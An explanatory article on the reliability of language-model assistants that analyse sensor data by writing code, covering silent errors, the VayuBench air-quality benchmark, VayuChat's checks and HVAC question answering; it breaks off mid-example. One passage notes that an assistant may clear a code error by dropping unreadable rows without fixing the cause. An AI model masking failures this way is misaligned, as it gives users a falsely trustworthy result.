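# Reliability of language-model assistants that analyse sensor time series by writing and running code

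## How an assistant turns sensor readings into an answer

A sensor time series is a sequence of readings from one sensor, each stored with the time it was taken. Sensors in offices, homes and cities record carbon dioxide, fine dust, temperature, electricity use and the number of people in a room. Answering a question about these readings used to require a purpose-built dashboard or an analyst who could write the query. With a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, the user can now ask in ordinary words. The model fetches the readings, writes and runs a short program to analyse them, and reports the result in a sentence or a chart.

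An assistant (or agent) is a language model that can call tools and decides its own next step. For sensor data, the tools are mainly a database and a program that runs code. The trace is the record of the assistant's queries, code, outputs and final answer. Most users see only the final answer, so when an earlier step contains a mistake, they see what looks like a valid result.

### One question, step by step

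An assistant asked "Was the meeting room too stuffy last week?" has to replace the question with one that has a numerical answer, because no sensor measures stuffiness. The usual stand-in is carbon dioxide (CO2), which people breathe out and which builds up when too little fresh air comes in. Sensors report it in parts per million (ppm). The new question could be "For how many hours with people in the room was CO2 above 1,000 ppm?"

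That swap involves several choices. *Which Buildings Are Artificial Intelligence-Ready?* (Jung, 2026), a study of which questions a building's data can answer, uses a limit of 1,000 ppm in its example questions and 800 ppm in one of its test questions. A room that stays around 900 ppm passes under the first limit and fails under the second. "Last week" could mean Monday to Sunday or the past seven days.

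Next the assistant must find the right sensor. Jung gives the trace of one simple request, the mean air temperature of an office zone on 2 January 2018, which took the agent six tool calls. The agent's first query returned nothing because it used relation names that the building's database does not contain. The second query searched by label and found that the zone called Perimeter_mid_ZN_4 in the question had the identifier Zone_F3_Z05. The agent then printed the start of the list of series, picked out the zone's temperature series, averaged the 24 hourly values in Python and submitted the correct answer, 24.2313 °C. If the search by name fails, an assistant may say that it cannot find the room or, worse, use the sensor next door.

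With the series in hand, the assistant writes code. Suppose it writes this:

```
week = co2.loc["2026-11-23":"2026-11-29"]
print(week.mean())
```

Suppose too that the readings are hourly, and that CO2 was at 1,400 ppm for the 20 hours that week when people used the room and 450 ppm for the 148 hours when it was empty. The code prints 563, and the assistant reports that the air was fresh, with an average of 563 ppm. The arithmetic is correct, but the average includes the hours when the room was empty, and people in the meetings were breathing air at 1,400 ppm.

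When the code fails with an error message, the message goes back to the model, which rewrites the program and tries again. This works well for typing mistakes, but a rewrite can also get rid of the message without fixing the cause, for instance by dropping every row that the code could not read.

Then the assistant has to read the output and put it into words. It can pick the wrong line of a long printout, lose a minus sign, or name the wrong item. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) gives an example of the last error, in which a query returns region A but the written answer reports region B. Charts can also mislead. If the sensor was offline from Tuesday to Thursday, an ordinary line chart may draw a straight line across the gap, making it look as if the sensor had recorded steady readings.

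A silent error is a wrong but normal-looking number or chart from code that ran without an error message. An example is "The average was 563 ppm, so the room was fine." *Fail Loudly* (2026) defines the term similarly, as plausible but incorrect output with no explicit sign of failure. A hallucinated figure is a number in the assistant's code or answer that comes neither from the data nor from the output of any code it ran. An example is "CO2 peaked at 1,850 ppm on Tuesday" when no query returned that reading and no program printed it. A limit such as 1,000 ppm also comes from outside the readings, but if the answer states it openly, the reader can see it and dispute it.

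Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, use "hallucination" more broadly, for fabricated or mistaken operations at any stage of an agent's work, and note that an early one can carry through the later steps. The narrower term is more useful for checking because it separates figures that have no source in the trace from silent errors, which come from the wrong source. Jung's test includes an example of a silent error. Asked for a thermostat's target temperature at a given hour, with no recorded series for it, the agent answered eight times with a fixed design value from the building's description. The value matched in four of the eight cases, but it could not show what the target had been at that hour.

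### Three designs

The simplest design pastes the readings into the prompt as text and lets the model answer directly. One week of one-minute readings is 10,080 numbers, which the model has to compare or average without a calculator while it generates words. *Making Sense of Sensors* (Rico and Larson, 2026), an MIT study, describes the resulting answers as typically generic, inaccurate or poorly grounded in the data. Using a simulated year of readings from household water tanks, the study found that adding statistical summaries and background on how the household uses water reduced hallucinations and contradictions with the data, as graded by language models. *AxolRAG*, Rico's project page for the same line of work, reports task success rates of 96.6% on synthetic data and 91.1% on real sensor data for a specially trained model given such context. Those scores rate the quality of explanations,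 so they do not show what share of the numbers was correct.

*Enabling Cloud-Level Accuracy in Edge AI through IoT Data Preprocessing* (Varol, Kołodziej and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models, run on local hardware, with yes/no questions about air quality and thermal comfort. With raw indoor readings pasted in and no step-by-step reasoning, the models were right 50.9% of the time, about the same as chance. Accuracy rose to 81.7% when ordinary software first compared the readings with the limits and gave the models short summary flags. For outdoor readings, it rose from 63.7% to 89.3%. The models were the same in both conditions, and the main difference was how much they had to compare numbers themselves.

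Free code generation goes further and gives the model a programming tool. Jung's agent could search the building's database, run Python and submit an answer or decline to give one, and its instructions included the line "Do the arithmetic in code, not in your head." The program can do anything the language allows, which suits questions that nobody foresaw. It also means that each question gets a new program that no one has tested. (*Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (2026) compares pasted readings, code alone and both together.)

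In the fixed-tools design, programmers write and test a set of functions in advance, and the model only chooses a function and fills in its settings. The air-quality assistant in *LLM-enhanced Air Quality Monitoring Interface via Model Context Protocol* (Pan and Nipu, 2025) works this way. When a user asks about conditions this hour, the model calls a function that fetches recent readings and then summarises them. Six experts gave its answers 4.84 out of 5 for absence of hallucination. However, they rated only 15 answers, and statistical agreement between them was low, which Pan and Nipu attribute partly to nearly all the scores being fours and fives.

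Fixed tools prevent the model from getting the formula wrong, but it can still choose the wrong inputs. A correct function for "mean CO2 between two dates" returns the wrong mean if the model passes it the wrong room. Akinpelu, Abbas and colleagues (2026) accounted for such errors in their scoring for *How Do Tool-Augmented LLM Agents Perform on Real-World Energy Analytics Tasks?* They gave agents tools for electricity-market data, tariffs and battery calculations, set 243 tasks, and marked an answer down if it used valid data for the wrong market, period or entity. They also marked down correct numbers that the agent had made up instead of retrieving. With fixed tools, a question that no function covers gets either no answer or the nearest function's answer.

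### What a clean run establishes

Running code avoids most of the slips that models make when they calculate in text. Python averages ten thousand readings as reliably as ten, and it gives the same result every time. But it checks only whether it can execute the code, not whether the code matches the user's request. A program can run without an error even if it uses last month's readings instead of last week's, or averages all hours when the user wanted only occupied ones.

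Researchers measure whether generated code runs separately from whether its answer is right. The execution rate, which some papers write as exec@1, is the share of programs that run without an error. The pass rate, or pass@1, is the share that run and give the right answer. In August 2026 Dutta and Moharir reported both for 100 database questions put to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. With a plain request for a query, 84% of the queries ran and 20% returned the right result. The same kind of gap appears with Indian air-quality data. Of the 20 correct answers, 11 came from a computation that failed Dutta and Moharir's checks, for example because it used the wrong operation for the question. Such an answer is right by luck and may become wrong when the data change.

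Jung's results from October 2026 look far better. The agent, built on the 27-billion-parameter open-weight model Qwen3.8, answered about 96% of questions correctly in a well-metered simulated office, and 375 of 394 on data from eight real buildings. It missed 120 of all 2,380 graded attempts. In 44 of these, it declined a question that could be answered from the data, mostly because it had not found the zone by its label. Another 20 ended with no answer, 14 had the right value in the wrong field, and 4 were marked wrong by an overly strict grader. The remaining 38, about 1.6% of all attempts, were plainly wrong. Of these, 13 swapped "occupied" and "unoccupied", and 25 had some other wrong value, item, sign or unit.

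Much of the gap between 20% and 96% must come from how the tests were set up. Dutta and Moharir's model wrote a single query per question, while Jung's agent had up to 25 turns to explore and correct itself. Every question in Jung's test stated its time window, units and answer format, so the agent never had to interpret a word like "stuffy". The test also had no questions about CO2. The simulated offices had no CO2 series, and only one of 37 real buildings with recorded data had linked a CO2 sensor to its database. The 96% figure therefore applies to questions that were already precise, unlike the meeting-room question.

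The mistakes that survive a clean run are often small choices in the middle of the code. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies of language models for heating, ventilation and air conditioning. In this September 2026 review they list valid Python code that silently does the wrong thing as a recurring failure in fault diagnosis and load forecasting, and they name three forms of it:

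- The code scales readings by the wrong reference period, such as a holiday week standing in for a normal one.
- It uses the wrong lag, meaning the delay between a cause and its effect, and pairs today's heating demand with the outdoor temperature from the wrong hour.
- It mistakes how sensors relate, for instance by treating the air entering a room as the air leaving it.

(The review gives only the types; the illustrations are added here.) Neubauer and colleagues report that such a fault does not show in a forecasting model's accuracy until someone tries the model on new data that behave differently. They give no rate, so the review supports the claim that this happens but provides little evidence of how often. They rated 63 of the 66 studies as research only, three as nearly ready for routine use and none as ready. A single reviewer did all the rating.

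Recomputation tests the computation by working out the same figure from the raw readings by a separate route and comparing it with the assistant's figure. Running the assistant's own code a second time does not count, since it would print 563 again.

### Why sensor readings are treacherous

A sensor table is less tidy than a table of sales, which has a row for each sale. Most of the mistakes it can lead to produce no error message.

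**Time zones and clock changes.** Many systems store times in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Berlin clocks run two hours ahead of UTC in summer, so code that selects 09:00 to 17:00 from UTC timestamps gets 11:00 to 19:00 local time and misses any meetings before 11:00. When the clocks go back, one local day has 25 hours and an hour of timestamps occurs twice, so a constant load seems to use 4% more energy that day. The building descriptions in Jung's real-building test gave no time zone. Jung read every hour as UTC and acknowledges that the questions about "occupied hours" therefore tested only the computation.

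**Uneven sampling.** Some sensors report only when the value moves, so readings crowd together while CO2 is changing and thin out when it is steady. A plain average then gives too much weight to the busy stretches. The remedy is a time-weighted mean, in which each reading counts for as long as it was in force:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{\sum_i x_i\,(t_{i+1}-t_i)}{\sum_i (t_{i+1}-t_i)}$$

Here $x_i$ is a reading, $t_i$ is when the sensor took it, and the last reading counts until the end of the period.

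**Gaps and stuck values.** Common analysis libraries skip missing readings when they average, so a week with two days missing yields a mean without a warning. Long gaps can also distort the time-weighted mean, which applies the last reading before a gap to the whole gap. A stuck sensor is harder to spot because it keeps sending readings. Of 2,683 series from Jung's eight real buildings, 25% failed a basic test for coverage and variation. All 104 occupancy series failed, as each showed a single value all year. Code that keeps only the "occupied" hours of such a room returns either the whole week or nothing.

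**Placeholder values.** Some systems store a number such as 0 or -999 when a sensor has failed, and code that doesn't check for it treats it as a reading. If ten of the empty hours in the meeting-room example contain -999, the weekly mean drops from 563 to 477 ppm, which is still believable for indoor air. A minimum of -999 would reveal the fault, but the assistant printed only the mean.

Power, in kilowatts, is the rate of energy use at a moment. Energy, in kilowatt-hours, is the total used over time. If a 2-kilowatt heater runs for an hour and is read every 15 minutes, its four readings sum to 8, but it uses 2 kilowatt-hours because each reading covers a quarter of an hour. Other meters store a running total, so the energy used is the last reading minus the first. Jung's simulated office records energy in joules, and its highest hourly use in one October was 5.22 billion joules, or 1,450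 kilowatt-hours. Units may also be missing. The data for the real buildings did not include a temperature unit, so Jung treated any air-temperature series with a median above 35 as Fahrenheit.

A database may list several CO2 sensors for one meeting room, such as one on the wall, one in the exhaust duct, and one that has since been replaced. An assistant can easily write code that averages all three, but the result is hard to justify. Picking the first match is no better unless the assistant states which sensor it used.

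A sensor can drift, meaning that its readings move away from the true value over months. Jung tested whether the agent could tell a temperature sensor that had drifted by 1 °C from a room that had become warmer because of new equipment. Only the air damper's position distinguished the two cases, because the damper opened only when the room had really warmed. The agent named the true cause in 7 of 40 attempts with the damper data and 2 of 40 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Recomputing the answer doesn't help with drift, because both calculations start from the same faulty readings. Detecting drift requires a second instrument or a calibration record.

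### How current the evidence is

Most published tests use models weaker than the best of late 2026. GPT-4 and GPT-4o form the largest group in the studies that Neubauer and colleagues reviewed, and their search stopped at March 2026. Akinpelu and colleagues (June 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, among others, all at a low reasoning setting to limit cost. *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (2026), a study of machine maintenance, is one of the few exceptions. It covers runs from September and October 2026 with GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting. The strongest agent worked for 32 minutes and used about 2.8 million tokens (word fragments) per run on average.

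A model's age can greatly affect its accuracy. Jung gave the same 66 questions and the same tools to the 2026 model and to Qwen2.5, a somewhat larger model from the same family released in 2024. The 2026 model got 65 right, and Qwen2.5 got 4. Error rates from older studies are therefore a poor guide to how a current assistant will perform on a well-specified question. They may be more informative when the problem is in the records, because a stronger model still cannot look up a time zone that nobody wrote down, although it can notice and report that the time zone is missing.

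## Air-quality data in India: code that runs and answers that are right

India's Central Pollution Control Board (CPCB) measures air pollution at more than 500 stations and publishes the readings. Since 2024 the Sustainability Lab at the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar has used them to build a chatbot (VayuBuddy), a test for language models (VayuBench) and a public assistant (VayuChat). VayuBench is the most useful of the three for judging reliability, because it reports both how often the code runs (the execution rate) and how often the answer is right (the pass rate) for 13 models.

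Most of the questions are about PM2.5, airborne particles less than 2.5 micrometres across. Stations report its concentration in micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³). PM10 covers all particles under 10 micrometres, so it includes PM2.5.

### From 45 questions to 5,000

*VayuBuddy* (Patel, Bachwana and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that answers questions about seven years of PM2.5 readings from 537 stations in 279 cities. The stations record every 15 minutes, but the chatbot used one value per station per day to save computing time. The language model received the column names, a list of rules and the user's question, but not the readings. It then wrote a Python program whose output became the answer.

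The rules defined some vague words in advance, for example that "pollution" generally means PM2.5. They also called for the number of data points behind every average, which gives a reader something to check. One rule could itself cause errors, because it listed the PM2.5 limits as 60 for India and 15 for the World Health Organization (WHO) without stating that both apply to daily averages. The annual limits are 40 for India and 5 for the WHO. A program that compares a city's yearly average of 50 with the listed limit of 60 finds that the city meets the Indian standard, although it is 10 over the annual limit.

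Patel and colleagues put together 45 test questions with an air-quality expert and wrote a correct program for each. A model scored one point for a right answer and zero if it wrote no code, its code crashed or its answer was wrong. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B got 39 out of 45, and the weakest of the ten models, Google's Gemma 7B, got 7. The Gemma and Mistral models mostly wrote programs that crashed. For the six questions that Llama 3.1 missed, the score doesn't show whether a user would have seen an error message or a wrong number.

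The models specialised in code failed on questions that needed facts missing from the table, such as the dates of the Covid lockdown or of festival seasons. A model has to supply such dates from memory, so it can hallucinate one in a program that otherwise works.

Acharya, Pisharodi and colleagues (2025), in *VayuBench and VayuChat*, built a much larger test and counted crashes separately. They used three tables:

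- daily PM2.5 and PM10 readings by station for 2017 to 2024
- money that the National Clean Air Programme (NCAP) paid to cities between 2019 and 2022
- the population and area of each state

The questions began as a set of 65, refined through a survey of policymakers, analysts and practitioners. These were turned into templates with slots for the place, date, pollutant and statistic. Filling the slots in every valid way gave about 26,000 questions, from which 5,000 were drawn. Google's Gemini reworded each one, and people checked that the meaning had not changed.

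Each model was given a description of the columns and instructions to write a Python function that takes the three tables and returns a single value, such as a number or the name of a state. It could not look at the data first or try again after an error. Each model wrote five programs per question, with some randomness in word choice so that they could differ, for a total of 25,000 programs per model and 325,000 overall. Acharya and colleagues tested only open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, because so many calls to commercial models would have cost too much.

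### The two rates and the gap between them

Suppose a model writes $n$ programs for each of $N$ questions. For question $i$, $r_i$ of the programs run without an error and $c_i$ give the right answer. Then

$$\text{exec@1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{r_i}{n}, \qquad \text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{n}$$

A program has to run to be right, so the execution rate (exec@1) minus the pass rate (pass@1) is the share of programs that ran but gave a wrong answer. If five programs are written for a question and one crashes, one runs but gives a wrong answer, and three give the right answer, exec@1 for that question is 0.8, pass@1 is 0.6 and the difference is 0.2.

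The best model, Qwen3-Coder-30B from Alibaba, had an execution rate of 0.99 and a pass rate of 0.79. About one program in five ran but gave a wrong answer, while one in a hundred crashed. The table gives the same figures for some of the other models Acharya and colleagues tested. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's scores.

| Model | Ran | Ran and right | Ran and wrong | Wrong, as a share of those that ran |
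|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 23% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 83% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 88% |
| Llama3.2-1B | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 | nearly all |

The weakest models mostly fail in ways the user can see. Llama3.2-1B produced invalid Python in 58% of its programs. The 3-billion-parameter Llama used undefined names in 62% of its programs, an error that occurs, for example, when code calls the pandas library without importing it. Mistral-7B's errors were mostly references to columns that do not exist, such as PM25 instead of PM2.5.

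The small Qwen models crash often and also produce about twice as many wrong answers from working code as the best model does. Frequent crashing doesn't make the remaining answers more reliable either. Mistral-7B's programs ran about a quarter of the time, and seven out of eight answers from those runs were wrong. The better models fail in a different way. About 95% of Qwen3-Coder-30B's failures come without an error message.

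The gap between how often the code runs and how often its answer is right is only an upper limit on silent errors. Strictly, a silent error is a wrong output that looks normal, and some of the wrong outputs do not. The gap also counts any answer that differs from the benchmark's as wrong, though the benchmark's answer is sometimes open to dispute.

### Asking again

Acharya and colleagues also report pass@2, the chance that at least one of two programs for the same question is right. The general formula is

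$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 - \frac{\binom{n-c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right)$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ programs drawn at random from the $n$ are all wrong. With $k = 1$ the formula reduces to the pass rate above. If three of five programs are right, pass@2 is 0.9, because only one of the ten possible pairs contains two wrong programs.

Allowing Qwen3-Coder-30B a second program per question raised its score only from 0.79 to 0.81 (pass@2). If its failures were random, the score would have risen to about 0.96. The model therefore tends to get a given question right every time or wrong every time. Based on the rounded scores, roughly 13% to 19% of the questions got no right answer in five attempts, and at most about 10% got a mix of right and wrong answers.

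This weakens the advice in Sustainability Lab's *Benchmark Results* to draw several samples to increase reliability. A second sample helps in the test because the grader can tell which of the two is right, but a user can't. Disagreement between samples would be a useful warning, but if five programs share the same mistake, they will give the same wrong answer.

### Which questions go wrong

Qwen3-Coder-30B's overall score hides large differences between types of question.

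| Type of question | Share of test | Ran | Ran and right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing places at one time | 48.8% | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Comparing both places and times | 24.6% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Trends over time | 12.2% | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Funding | 4.4% | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Population | 3.8% | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Land area | 3.7% | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Patterns, such as days above a limit | 2.5% | 0.81 | 0.56 |

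Nearly half the test consists of questions like "which state had the highest average PM2.5 in May 2023", and the model answers almost all of these correctly. Its pass rate on the remaining questions is about 0.61. Questions that involve both place and time, such as which state improved most between two years, account for about 60% of all its programs that ran but gave wrong answers. The share of programs that ran on these place-and-time questions was 1.00 to two decimal places, but half the programs gave wrong answers.

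A user who asked only the first type of question would find the assistant very reliable. If they then asked the second type, they could not tell from the look of the answers that the assistant was less reliable on these questions.

The funding score is harder to explain. Sustainability Lab attributes it to the difficulty of joining several tables, but the population questions also require joins, and the model got 80% of those right. The sample funding program in Sustainability Lab's *Benchmark Categories* uses only the funding table. It finds the year with the highest average payment and returns the part of the column's name after "FY", such as "2019-20". If the grader compares text exactly, it would have failed a program that returned "FY 2019-20", even though the year was right. The effect of such formatting differences on the score is unknown.

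### Two wrong programs

Acharya and colleagues published fragments of two programs that ran and gave wrong answers. The first concerns union territories, regions that India's central government administers directly. The question, in shortened form, is "UT area with 3rd max PM2.5+PM10", and the expected answer is 42241, an area in square kilometres. The model wrote:

```
data.groupby('city')[['PM2.5','PM10']].sum()
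```

The correct program groups by state and takes the mean:

```
main_data.groupby('state')[['PM2.5','PM10']].mean()
```

Grouping by city is wrong because the question is about ranking territories. Summing the daily readings is a second mistake, which Acharya and colleagues do not discuss. The sum grows with the number of stations and the length of the record. For example, if one city has two stations that both read 80 and another has ten that all read 40, the daily sums are 160 and 400, so the cleaner city ranks as more polluted.

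The question is also odd, because PM10 already includes PM2.5 and adding them counts the fine particles twice. Templates that combine every valid column and operation can produce such questions, and a model can match the reference answer only by computing a quantity that an air-quality scientist would not use.

In the second example, the question asks which state had the third-lowest 25th percentile for PM10 on 31 March 2023. (A quarter of the readings lie below the 25th percentile.) The expected answer is Haryana, and the model's program returned 31.3582. Its last step was:

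```
state_percentiles.nsmallest(3).iloc[2]
```

This code finds the three lowest percentiles and takes the value of the third. Replacing `.iloc[2]` with `.index[2]` would return the name of the corresponding state instead. The earlier steps may have been right.

Both programs count equally in the gap between the two rates, but one error is easier to catch than the other. Anyone who asks for a state and gets 31.3582 will notice, and a simple check against a list of states could catch the error automatically. A program that ranks the wrong units by the wrong statistic can still return a plausible area, and then only someone who reads the code or recomputes the figure will find the mistake.

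### How many days was Mumbai above the limit?

No model in the 2024 test could answer "How many days in 2023 did Mumbai exceed the WHO's PM2.5 guidelines?" Patel and colleagues attribute this to the models ignoring that a city can have several stations. The table has one row per station per day, so a program that filters for Mumbai and counts the rows above 15 µg/m³ counts a day several times if several stations exceeded the guideline that day.

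Three invented stations over three days are enough to show the problem:

| | Station A | Station B | Station C | City mean | Stations above 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 10 | 16 | 22 | 16 | 2 |
| Day 2 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 25 | 3 |
| Day 3 | 9 | 10 | 17 | 12 | 1 |

Three short programs give three different counts:

```
mumbai = data[data["city"] == "Mumbai"]
high = mumbai[mumbai["PM2.5"] > 15]

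len(high)                                        # 6
high["Timestamp"].nunique()                      # 3
(mumbai.groupby("Timestamp")["PM2.5"].mean() > 15).sum()   # 2
```

The first result, six, is the number of station-days, meaning readings above the limit. It cannot be a number of days, because the record covers only three. Over a full year with many stations, counting station-days as days can give a total above 365. In a cleaner city, though, the total might be 90, which nobody would question.

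The other two results are both counts of days. At least one station was above the limit on three days, and the city average was above it on two. The question could mean either. A parent living near Station C might want the first count, and an official comparing Mumbai with other cities might prefer the second. Stating the rule in the answer, such as "on 2 days the average of the three stations was above 15", lets the reader judge whether the count suits their purpose.

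Missing readings can also change the count even when the air has not changed, because they change which stations are in the average. If Station C is offline on day 1, the mean of the other two is 13, and the count based on the city mean drops from 2 to 1.

VayuBench includes a version of the same question covering the past five years. The reference program in Sustainability Lab's *Benchmark Categories* counts the dates with any station above 15, which would give 3 in the example. A model that averages the stations first gets no credit. On this type of question, GPT-OSS-20B's programs ran 81% of the time and were right 6% of the time. A score that low could come from consistently reading the questions differently or from repeating an ordinary mistake. The published examples include none of these programs, so they don't show which.

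### Problems with the reference answers

The Mumbai program also counts its five years back from the date of the run. The data stop at the end of 2024, so a run in December 2026 covers only about three years. If the expected answer comes from an earlier run, a correct program can be marked wrong because it covers a different period.

Another reference program answers "Which state showed the second smallest decrease in PM10 between 2020 and 2023?" It subtracts each state's 2023 average from its 2020 average, sorts the differences from low to high and returns the second. If four states have differences of −12, −5, 3 and 8, PM10 rose in the first two and fell in the other two. The program returns the state with −5, but most people would choose the state with 8. This question belongs to the place-and-time group, in which the best model scored 0.50. Some of the answers marked wrong in this group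 may therefore be better than the reference answers, but nobody has published a count.

The comparison between years can also mislead, because it averages whichever stations reported in each year. If a state opened new stations in cleaner districts between 2020 and 2023, its average pollution level would fall even if pollution at every old station stayed the same.

To find the state with the highest "population-weighted average PM2.5", the reference program multiplies each state's average by its population and picks the largest product. A state with 200 million people and an average of 60 µg/m³ therefore ranks above a state with 20 million people and an average of 100 µg/m³, with a product of 12,000 million against 2,000 million. This product measures total exposure and largely follows population, whereas a population-weighted average would still be in µg/m³.

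Vague wording adds to the uncertainty. One template asks which city "reported the highest PM2.5" in a given month, which could mean the highest single day or the highest monthly average. Rewording doesn't help if the original is unclear. Gemini reworded "Which city has the lowest PM2.5 in 2022?" to ask for the city with "minimal PM2.5 levels", but neither version specifies which statistic to use. In the 2024 test, Patel and colleagues classed the similar question "Which city witnessed the lowest PM2.5?" as one about raw readings.

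The funding data can also mislead. VayuChat's data file, visible in *Added new datasets and fixed gemini models*, a proposed change to the app's code, repeats one spending figure for every city in a state, apparently the state's total. It lists spending of 22.91 crore rupees (229.1 million) for each of the 13 cities in its Andhra Pradesh entries, including Visakhapatnam, which received 0.12 crore, about 190 times less. The file therefore can't be used to answer one of VayuBench's example questions, which is about the average utilisation rate across all funded cities. It is unclear whether the benchmark used the same figures. The sample rows in Sustainability Lab's *Datasets* show a total of 156 crore for Delhi, compared with 11.25 crore in VayuChat's file.

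The size of the test is uncertain. The paper gives 5,000 questions, but the category counts on Sustainability Lab's website add up to 10,034, with the same percentage in each category.

Ambiguous questions don't explain the whole gap between code that runs and answers that are right, because the programs that grouped by the wrong unit or returned a number when asked for a state were wrong under any reading. But the 0.20 for Qwen3-Coder-30B reflects both the model's mistakes and disagreements over what the question meant, and a user faces both. The test also leaves out everyday phrasing, charts and longer explanations, because its templates follow pandas operations closely and every answer is a single value.

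### VayuChat and its checks

Anyone with a browser can use VayuChat. Acharya, Pisharodi and colleagues (2025) say in *VayuChat* that they had the model write code, instead of giving it the raw table, mainly to reduce hallucinations. The assistant uses the benchmark's data plus weather readings and more pollutants, and it can return text, tables or charts. Each answer comes with its code, which an expert can read. In the September 2025 version of the app, the code is hidden until the user opens a panel, and many of the intended users, such as journalists and members of the public, could not follow it.

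Code calculates the numbers from the data, but the text describing them can still make claims the data don't support. In a case study of Delhi's pollution in December 2024, Acharya and colleagues write that a small drop in wind speed made air quality worse "within hours". The dataset has only one value per day, so it cannot show changes within hours. They also call the correlations between carbon monoxide, nitrogen dioxide and PM2.5 "strong", though the values are between 0.30 and 0.47. Even at the highest value, a linear relationship with carbon monoxide accounts for about 22% of the variation in PM2.5.

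The benchmark paper describes a "verification layer" in VayuChat that checks the generated code against the tables' columns and constraints from the benchmark, and it mentions automatic repair after a crash. The app's September 2025 code, shown in *Added new datasets and fixed gemini models*, contains neither. The app directly runs the code in the model's reply, and after a crash it shows the user an error message and suggests rephrasing the question. Other versions may work differently. In this one, the checks are instructions in the prompt, so they work only if the model writes them into each new program.

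Even a perfect check on column names would have a limited effect. It would catch a nonexistent column such as `PM25`, which would crash the program anyway, but it would miss `city` used where the question needs `state`, because both columns exist. About 1% of Qwen3-Coder-30B's programs use column names that don't exist, while about 20% run but give wrong answers.

The prompt also tells programs to stop if no rows are left after filtering, which catches a misspelt city or a year outside the record, and to report "Insufficient data" if fewer than ten are left. But each row is a station-day, so a city with 30 stations passes with a single day of data, while a town with one station needs ten days. The nine readings in the Mumbai example would also fail. With one more day of data, all three programs would pass, including the one that counts station-days.

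Two of the instructions can themselves distort an answer:

- The prompt recommends removing missing values with `.dropna()`. Without further settings, this command deletes a row if any column is empty. A station that has no ozone monitor would lose all its rows, even for a question about PM2.5.
- To select a city, the prompt recommends a search for text that contains the city's name. A search for "Mumbai" also picks up any stations under "Navi Mumbai", which the funding table lists as a separate city.

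The checks also do not test whether the data can answer the question. The app's back-up list of sample questions includes "What are peak pollution hours?", which daily data cannot answer. If the timestamps contain only dates, pandas treats each one as midnight, and a program that groups the readings by hour finds a single group, hour 0. It could then report that pollution peaks at midnight. The checks would miss this error because the data are not empty, there are far more than ten rows, and every column name is correct.

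The app has a "Retry" button for unsatisfactory answers. The button sends the same question to the model again with randomness turned off, so the new program will usually be much like the old one.

### Scores since 2025

The benchmark scores do not apply directly to VayuChat. Its default model in September 2025, GPT-OSS-120B, was not among the 13 models tested, and the app did not offer the top scorer, Qwen3-Coder-30B. It did offer Qwen3-32B, which scored almost as well, but the benchmark gave that model a different prompt and fewer columns to choose from than the app did.

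The project's main page, Sustainability Lab's *VayuBench*, lists no scores for commercial models or for models newer than the original 13. It reports that extra training raises the pass rate of 3-billion-parameter models by 45% to 75%. If that is a relative gain and applies to Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, its pass rate would rise from 0.33 to between 0.48 and 0.58, still below the 0.69 of the 14-billion-parameter version without extra training. Because the training examples come from the benchmark's own questions, a model can learn the benchmark's conventions, such as counting a day if any station is above the limit, and score higher without getting better at air-quality analysis in general.

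Current models would probably do much better than those of 2025, as Jung's comparison of an older and a newer Qwen model suggests. The agent in that comparison could also inspect the data and correct itself. Such an agent could notice that Mumbai has several stations, which the models of 2024 missed. It would still have to choose between 3 days and 2, or ask which the user meant.

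## Heating and cooling data: missing readings and everyday wording

The air-quality tables held one value per station per day, whereas heating and cooling systems may store a reading every minute. Their sensors sometimes stop reporting, and many of the people asking questions are occupants who don't know their room's name in the database. *LLM-based Question-Answer Framework for Sensor-driven HVAC System Interaction* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes JARVIS, a system built for this setting. The team, from Yonsei University, LG Electronics and the University of Michigan, used a year of one-minute readings from 156 heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) units in a large building.

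### A first attempt with plain database queries

Before designing JARVIS, Lee and colleagues tried the obvious approach of having a model translate each question directly into SQL, the standard database query language. They used a year of data from three rooms, covering only the room temperature and the temperature the user had set. HVAC experts wrote 80 questions, each with a correct query. The model was an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, further trained to write SQL.

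Each question came in two wordings, one that an occupant might use, such as "How hot is our room?", and one in the database's terms, such as "What is the current roomtemp of room101?" For the everyday wording, the prompt included a list matching ordinary terms to database terms. Even with this list, fewer than 40% of the model's queries for the everyday wording returned exactly the right result. The model did much better with the database wording. A list of terms can match "our room" to room101, but it can't show whether "how hot" means the latest reading or today's maximum.

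The other queries either failed with an error or ran and returned something else. Lee and colleagues call the second outcome a partial match, even when nothing in the result was right. If such a result looks normal, it is a silent error.

Four HVAC experts then traced the failures that occurred with the database wording, where vocabulary was not the problem. Most came from long, nested queries that the model wrote to do everything in one statement. SQL has a function for finding the highest temperature but not the time it occurred, so the model needed more complicated code to find the time. Missing readings were another major cause. Failed sensors had left many empty entries, which databases mark as NULL. The prompt included an instruction to exclude them, which takes only the condition `IS NOT NULL`, but the model often omitted it.

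### What one missing reading can do

These invented readings come from a room whose sensor failed at 11:00:

| Time | roomtemp (°C) |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | 22.0 |
| 10:00 | 23.5 |
| 11:00 | NULL |
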